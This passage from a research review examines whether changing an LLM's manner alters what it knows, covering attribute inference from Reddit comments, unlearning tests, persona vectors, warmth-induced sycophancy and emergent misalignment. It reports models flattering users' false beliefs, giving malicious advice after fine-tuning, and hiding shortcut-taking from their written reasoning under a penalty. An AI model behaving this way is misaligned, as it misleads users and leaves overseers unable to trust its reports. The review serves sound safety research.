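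The researchers collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit users and labelled eight attributes by hand, including age, income, occupation and location. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. It was most accurate on sex (97.8%) and least accurate on income (62.5%). The labels were the researchers' own judgements, not facts confirmed by the users, so the figures measure agreement with careful human readers. When labelling, the researchers could also see which forums the comments came from and search the web for the harder cases. They estimate that using the models cost about a hundredth as much as human labelling.

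The models behind these results are now several generations old. Accuracy in the Llama 2 family rose from 51% in the smallest version to 66% in the largest, so current models are probably better. In its 2026 guidelines on web scraping, the EDPB lists inference about individuals as a risk in addition to memorisation.

Removing explicit details from the text helped only partly. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55% after a commercial tool deleted places, names, dates, ages and other details. Accuracy across attributes fell by 41 percentage points on the easiest cases but by less than eight on the hardest. The model could still use local slang and incidental details. Rewriting a comment in neutral English might remove the slang, but a faithful paraphrase would still mention the hook turn, because it is part of what the commuter says.

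Deleting memorised strings can't prevent this kind of inference, because the model doesn't need them. Staab and colleagues found that the models had memorised nothing from the comments beyond a few common quotations and web addresses. The evidence about the commuter was in the prompt, and the model supplied only the general knowledge that Melbourne has hook turns. To block the inference by unlearning, a developer would have to remove facts about Melbourne's traffic and about every other local custom. Refusing requests for such inferences is more practical, but in 2023 the tested companies' models refused only between 0% and 10.7% of them, and some refusals seemed to be responses to other sensitive subjects in the comments.

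The board's other draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), draws a similar distinction. Someone might infer from the statement that green is a popular colour that Connor likes green. The inference is personal data about Connor, but the statement isn't. The board suggests checking whether an inference depends on someone's records by comparing results produced with and without them. Suppose a model trained on a woman's old posts can locate her from a new comment 86% of the time, and a model trained without them can do so 85% of the time. Erasing her old posts would then barely reduce the risk of her being located.

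### Comparing models with and without the person

The evidence favours the graded view for facts stored in the weights. Unlearning carries over to some names and questions but not others, and in TOFU the damage to other knowledge fades with distance from the forgotten authors. Facts that survive without the name also fit the view that models store meaning separately from wording, but unlearning does not yet reach that meaning reliably. Building separation into the model has a stronger practical case, since Zhao and colleagues removed facts about invented authors just by deleting database entries. Only the output-based view offers a remedy for attributes the model infers, since there is no stored record to delete.

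The board's comparison with and without someone's records also suggests how to design a decisive test. Researchers could invent several families whose members share surnames, employers and some facts, and give each person a nickname and a telephone number. They would train one model on everyone and a control model on everyone except the people to be forgotten, then edit the first model to remove those people, using only some of their names. They would test both models on questions that identify each forgotten person by full name, by a nickname not used in the edit, by description or through a chain of questions, and subtract the control's accuracy from the edited model's for each route. If the gap was near zero on every route and stayed there after further training on unrelated text, that would be strong evidence of removal.

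The same gap, measured for relatives and namesakes, would show how much the edit damaged the model's knowledge of other people. Facts that belong to two people would be scored separately. The researchers would also check whether anyone else's telephone number had become easier to extract. If meaning is separate from wording, an edit that averages over several names should close the gap for the unused nickname without damaging knowledge of relatives. On the graded view, the gap should grow as questions move further from the names in the edit, and knowledge of relatives should suffer most where they share most with the forgotten person. If only the control and models designed for deletion pass, separation has to come from training. All the models should be equally good at guessing a stranger's home city from a new comment. If an edit makes a model worse at this, it has damaged general knowledge.

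## Persona: can the manner of speaking change without changing the claims?

Changing a persona resembles the copyright task, because in both the developer wants to change how a model speaks without changing what it knows. A company might want its assistant to sound like a kind friend and still tell a worried user that coughing doesn't stop a heart attack. After the persona change, the model may lose that fact, or it may keep the fact but stop stating it.

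If models store meaning separately from manner, a developer should be able to change the tone freely without making the answers less accurate. Huang and colleagues proposed the shared-machinery view to explain recitation. If extended to personas, it predicts that a marked change of manner will somewhat reduce a model's general ability. On the graded view, small changes should do little harm and large ones more, and some traits should be easier to separate from the facts than others. Those who think separation must be built in would expect a trained model to keep any links between tone and claims in its training text until further training breaks them. The output-based view predicts very little here, and its proponents would recommend checking the tone and truth of each answer separately.

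### Persona vectors

In 2025 a group at Anthropic led by Chen (not the Chen who worked on data filtering) introduced persona vectors. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on how developers train chatbots, the method needs only a description of a trait in ordinary language. Researchers prompt the model either to show the trait or to avoid it, then average its activations over each group of answers. As with style vectors, the persona vector *v* is the first average minus the second. Researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of *v* to its activations as it writes, using a positive multiple to strengthen the trait or a negative one to weaken it. They can also check whether the trait is present, without steering, by measuring how far the activations lie along *v*.

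When both groups answer the same questions, the subject largely cancels out, but differences in their claims remain. If a user believes the earth is flat, a sycophantic answer, one that tells him what he wants to hear, differs from a frank answer in both its tone and its claims about the earth. A vector for sycophancy will therefore contain both differences, and careful prompting can't prevent this.

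How much steering harms general ability depends heavily on the trait and the steering strength. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reports that steering during use pushed unwanted traits below 6% in almost every case while more than 89% of the output stayed coherent. The exception was Llama's tendency to make things up, where coherence fell to 40% at the strongest setting. Preventative steering, which applies the vector during fine-tuning, kept coherence steady but suppressed the traits only partly. Both methods also affected how readily models refused harmful requests, usually for the better. Each result comes from a single run, and a coherent answer can still be false.

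*Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) measured accuracy directly while steering individual features instead of persona vectors. Without steering, Llama-8B scored 66.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25%. Steering it to be concise or diplomatic lowered this to 60.8%. Steering it to be humorous lowered it to 32.2%, and to be "educational", surprisingly, to 24.7%. The losses were smaller in a 70-billion-parameter model. In the worst cases the answers became incoherent, so the steering had probably disrupted the model's ability to answer at all, and the scores are weak evidence of which facts it still stored.

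*PERSONA* (2026) reports no such loss on MMLU or on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. However, its system sets the steering strength separately for each prompt, and on MMLU it set values near zero. This is sensible engineering, but because the model's manner hardly changed on MMLU, the result there doesn't show whether manner can be separated from knowledge.

Traits also interact. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that two traits that each respond well to steering can interfere when combined, while traits that come naturally to a model act as anchors. It concludes that traits do not behave like a row of independent sliders.

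### The assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used a similar method to map whole characters. They listed 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, and had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in each role under five different prompts. They kept the answers that a judge model rated as sufficiently in character and averaged the models' activations for those answers into vectors for each role.

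The role vectors differed mainly along a few directions, and the most important of these was nearly the same in all three models. Reviewers and consultants lay towards one end of it, with the default assistant persona almost at the extreme, and bards and ghosts lay towards the other end. The researchers defined the assistant axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average of the role vectors.

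Steering Qwen away from the assistant end changed its claims about itself. When asked to play an economist and say where it came from, the unsteered model answered that Alibaba had developed it, while the steered model answered that it was born in São Paulo. The weights hadn't changed, so the model hadn't lost the information about Alibaba. It was answering as the economist, a character for whom the true answer about Qwen would be false.

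Models also moved along the axis with nobody steering them, especially when users discussed emotional troubles or pressed the model about its own nature. To limit this drift, Lu and colleagues introduced activation capping:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *h* is an activation, *v* is the assistant axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the activation's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose *v* has length 1 and τ is 5. An activation at 7 stays where it is, because min(2, 0) is 0. An activation at 2 gives min(−3, 0) = −3, so the formula adds 3*v* and brings it up to 5. The formula changes only the activation's position along the axis.

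Capping activations in eight of Qwen's 64 layers, or 16 of Llama's 80, cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that ask the model to play a character likely to comply. Scores on four benchmarks, covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, held up, though the researchers also used those benchmarks to choose their settings. This is good evidence that developers can constrain a persona in the activations without damaging what a model knows, but weaker evidence that they can give it a new one, since capping pulls the model back towards the persona its developers trained.

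The axis seems to come partly from ordinary text. Steering a model towards the assistant end before it has been trained as an assistant makes it describe itself as a therapist or a consultant, and as friendly and kind. If a model learned its helpful manner from helpful people in its training data, it may also have learned how they handle unwelcome facts.

### Training a model to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a warmer manner makes models less accurate. They had GPT-4o rewrite each of the 3,667 answers in 1,617 real user conversations with ChatGPT to be warmer while preserving its exact meaning. They checked 50 of the rewrites against the originals, then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o.

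The original and warm versions then answered questions on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models made more errors on all four, with increases of 4.9 percentage points on trivia and 8.6 on medicine. The researchers also added remarks to the questions, such as an expression of sadness or a mistaken belief ("What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."). The gap between the warm and original models depended on what the user said:

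| Question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| With nothing added | 7.4 |
| User defers to the model or admires it | 5.2 |
| User expresses an emotion | 8.9 |
| User is sad | 11.9 |
| User states a wrong belief | 11 |
| User states a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These averages allow for differences between models and tasks, so they are a better guide to the typical effect than the range of 10 to 30 points in the paper's summary. Even 7.4 points is substantial, since the original models made few errors on some tasks. Errors rose by an average of 60% relative to each task's starting rate. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary for general readers, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives the coughing myth as an example. Most models call it a hoax, but a warm one may call coughing an interesting response.

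Several controls help isolate the cause. Warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before. They scored about the same on MMLU and school mathematics, except for Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Their answers were shorter, but controlling for length only reduced the average effect to 7.0 points.

In the most informative control, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with the answers rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The resulting models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. A developer can therefore make a model's manner much blunter with little or no loss of accuracy. This fits the graded view better than the idea that manner and claims are either wholly separable or wholly entangled.

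The warm models' MMLU scores suggest that they still had most of the facts but stopped asserting some of them. Agreeing with users explains part of this, but errors also rose on trivia questions with nothing added, where there was no user belief to agree with. The definition of warmth may also have contributed, because it included "validating language", and validating a person's feelings can easily lead to validating her mistakes.

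*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) attributes much of the decline to the conversations themselves, which differ from the models' earlier training data, rather than to the warm rewriting. It bases this on controls trained on the same data. That is a reasonable concern about old ChatGPT transcripts, but the cold models learned from the same transcripts without getting worse, so the transcripts can't explain the whole gap unless cold rewriting repairs the damage. The paper also found that reinforcement learning aimed at empathy, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers, weakened factual recall and honesty about beliefs. Adapting tone to the task did better on honesty and sycophancy, but no approach was best at everything.

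Prompting a model to be warm can also make it less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues asked for warmth in the prompt without changing the weights, and accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b when users stated wrong beliefs. The losses were generally smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning.

One might hope to subtract the sycophancy from the warmth. If *w* is the warmth vector and *s* the sycophancy vector, then

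*w*′ = *w* − (*w*·*s* / ‖*s*‖²) *s*

is at right angles to *s*. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) tried to separate the two in this way and still had trouble making a model warmer and less sycophantic at once. Steering against sycophancy alone made the model less warm. Perpendicular vectors evidently don't guarantee independent behaviour, since later layers can combine whatever they receive.

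### Asking for an expert

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) tested six models and found that telling a model it is an expert, which people often do in the hope of better answers, made it less accurate on factual questions. Every version of the expert persona lowered accuracy on MMLU in all four groups of subjects, and the shortest version lowered it least. On MT-Bench, which scores written answers out of ten, expert prompts lowered scores by 0.65 points in coding, 0.20 in the humanities and 0.10 in mathematics.

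These losses are mostly small, and a prompt can't delete anything from the weights. The paper suggests that the persona puts the model into a mode for following instructions at the expense of recall. If so, this is another case of a model failing to retrieve something it still stores, as Calderon and colleagues found with ordinary questions. The same prompts also improved alignment, so an expert persona may help when the task is to follow a format or refuse a dangerous request, but hurt when the user wants a fact such as a date.

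### A model trained on old bird names

In *Weird Generalization* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on outdated bird names. According to *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), the model took on a nineteenth-century persona and behaved as though it were living in that period, in conversations unrelated to birds.

A list of bird names contains no information about Victorian politics or machinery, so the model must already have known how a person of that time would speak. It probably treated the old names as evidence about who was speaking. Models can certainly produce the manner without any such training. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark for representing the past, reports that when GPT-6 is told to write something from 1884, a judge model usually dates the result to within four years. (It overdoes the period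 style, with too many thees and thous.)

That still leaves open whether the training also changed what the model represents as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, investigated this for other personas, including Darwin and Thucydides. Their test statements were false, but the historical figure would have accepted them. One for Darwin is that light travels through the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists thought filled space. To see how a model represented such statements, the researchers trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones using the activations. They put its scores on a common scale:

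*s* = (score − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements)

A statement that scores like a typical falsehood gets 0, and one that scores like a typical truth gets 1. The "lift" is how much *s* rises after an intervention. They also had the model assert each falsehood and then challenged it ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree."), and asked questions whose answers depended on the falsehood. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

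| Training | Lift | Defended the falsehood | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After the first kind of training, the model adopted the right identity in 98% of answers, but the probe's reading hardly changed. When challenged about the aether, the model often withdrew the claim while staying in character. Prompting alone had a similarly shallow effect. Open Character Training, a longer procedure that teaches a model a character's voice and outlook from a written description, had a deeper effect. Models trained this way also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

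The last row needs careful reading because it covers different statements from the other rows, such as denials of historical atrocities. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that their probe may respond to how plausible a statement sounds, or how likely it is to occur in text, rather than to whether the model treats it as true. But the probe's scores did weakly predict which falsehoods a model would defend.

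These experiments suggest that the bird-name model was portraying a nineteenth-century speaker while still representing modern facts as true. The analogy is imperfect because Sturgeon and colleagues trained on answers given openly in character, whereas the bird-name model had to infer a speaker from the names. The two kinds of training may therefore differ in how deeply they change a model.

It is also hard to tell in advance whether a dataset will change a model's persona. Ye and colleagues built an automatic search for training sets that look ordinary but have surprising effects, and found 6,575 of them across eight behaviours. Most methods in the search used only about 150 questions and answers per dataset. Machine-learning researchers who were shown 64 datasets were right 63% of the time when identifying a behaviour that the data would induce, against 50% for guessing. A leading language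 model was right 86% of the time. Ye and colleagues also mention a real case in which data meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills made it less honest.

### Emergent misalignment

Earlier in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises two controls. Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. The second control is especially informative because it also taught the model to write flawed code, but differed in the kind of person who would write it.

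Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. A model trained only on incorrect advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. They then broke GPT-4o's activations down into about 2.1 million features and looked for those that had become more active after the training. One stood out, which they named the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

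Two further results suggest that the training selected a character the model could already portray. Reinforcement learning also produced misalignment, although it gives a model only a score for each answer and no malicious text to imitate. After training on insecure code, fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment. If the model had forgotten how to write secure code, or what is wrong with robbing banks, 200 examples would probably have been too few to reteach it.

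Sturgeon and colleagues' probe results suggest the opposite. Emergent misalignment moved the probes' truth scores more than any persona did, particularly for false statements about atrocities, and it greatly rotated the direction that separates true from false. Most of this training used bad medical advice, but the falsity of that advice can't be the whole explanation, because insecure code produced the same shift in a Qwen model. The amount of training doesn't explain the shift either, since a character given a matching amount moved the scores less.

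The two sets of findings are compatible. Training may select an existing character and thereby change which statements the model treats as true, and brief training on ordinary examples might reverse both changes. Researchers could easily check this by running the truth probes again after the 200 harmless examples. If the scores returned to normal along with the behaviour, that would show that the model had retained the facts and that changing the character was enough for it to state them again.

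### A penalty that changed the account and not the conduct

Developers can also change a model's written reasoning without changing what underlies it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case of this, which *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any released model, that applied a penalty for shortcuts (getting a good score without doing the task properly) to the reasoning the model wrote before its answers.

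Over the run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones increased from about 11 to about 46.

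In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the decline. This was one small run, and it concerns what a model does, whereas the warmth experiments concern what it knows. Still, it is a clear example of suppression, because training changed the model's account of its behaviour but not the behaviour itself. An auditor who trusted that account would have been worse off than before the penalty.

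### Telling a warm model to be blunt

The view that models store meaning separately predicted what models know better than what they claim. Persona fine-tuning barely changed the results of truth probes, and most warm models kept their general knowledge, but many of the answers users received got worse. The shared-machinery view predicted general damage, which appeared mainly when a small model was heavily steered. The graded view fits the range of results best, since a blunt manner did almost no harm and a warm one did a good deal. It would be more convincing if its supporters could predict which traits will do harm. Checking outputs revealed the warm models' errors, and in Google's run, checking the solutions revealed what the reasoning left out.

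The prediction that training must break the link between tone and claims is largely untested. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist might offer. Researchers could try this with four copies of one model, all trained on the same conversations. The first copy would learn from the original answers, the second from cold rewrites, the third from warm rewrites, and the fourth from warm rewrites in which the assistant also corrects the user's mistakes. People would check that every rewrite in the second and third sets made the same claims as the original answer.

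All four copies would then answer factual questions from sad users with mistaken beliefs, first as trained and then with an instruction to be blunt. The copy trained on the original answers would show how much training on the conversations alone reduces accuracy, which would settle the dispute over the transcripts. If the warm copy became accurate again when told to be blunt, it still had the facts but had stopped stating them. If the fourth copy was accurate without that instruction, developers could train a model to be both kind and correct. If the warm copy stayed wrong even when blunt, and the truth probes had also shifted, then training the model to change its manner had also changed its knowledge.

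Researchers could use the same probes to study the effect of the bird names. They would train a model on the old names until it answered as a Victorian would, then probe how it represents statements about the aether. A lift near 0.05 would mean that the model was only imitating a Victorian, while one near 0.28 would suggest that the training had changed what it treats as true.
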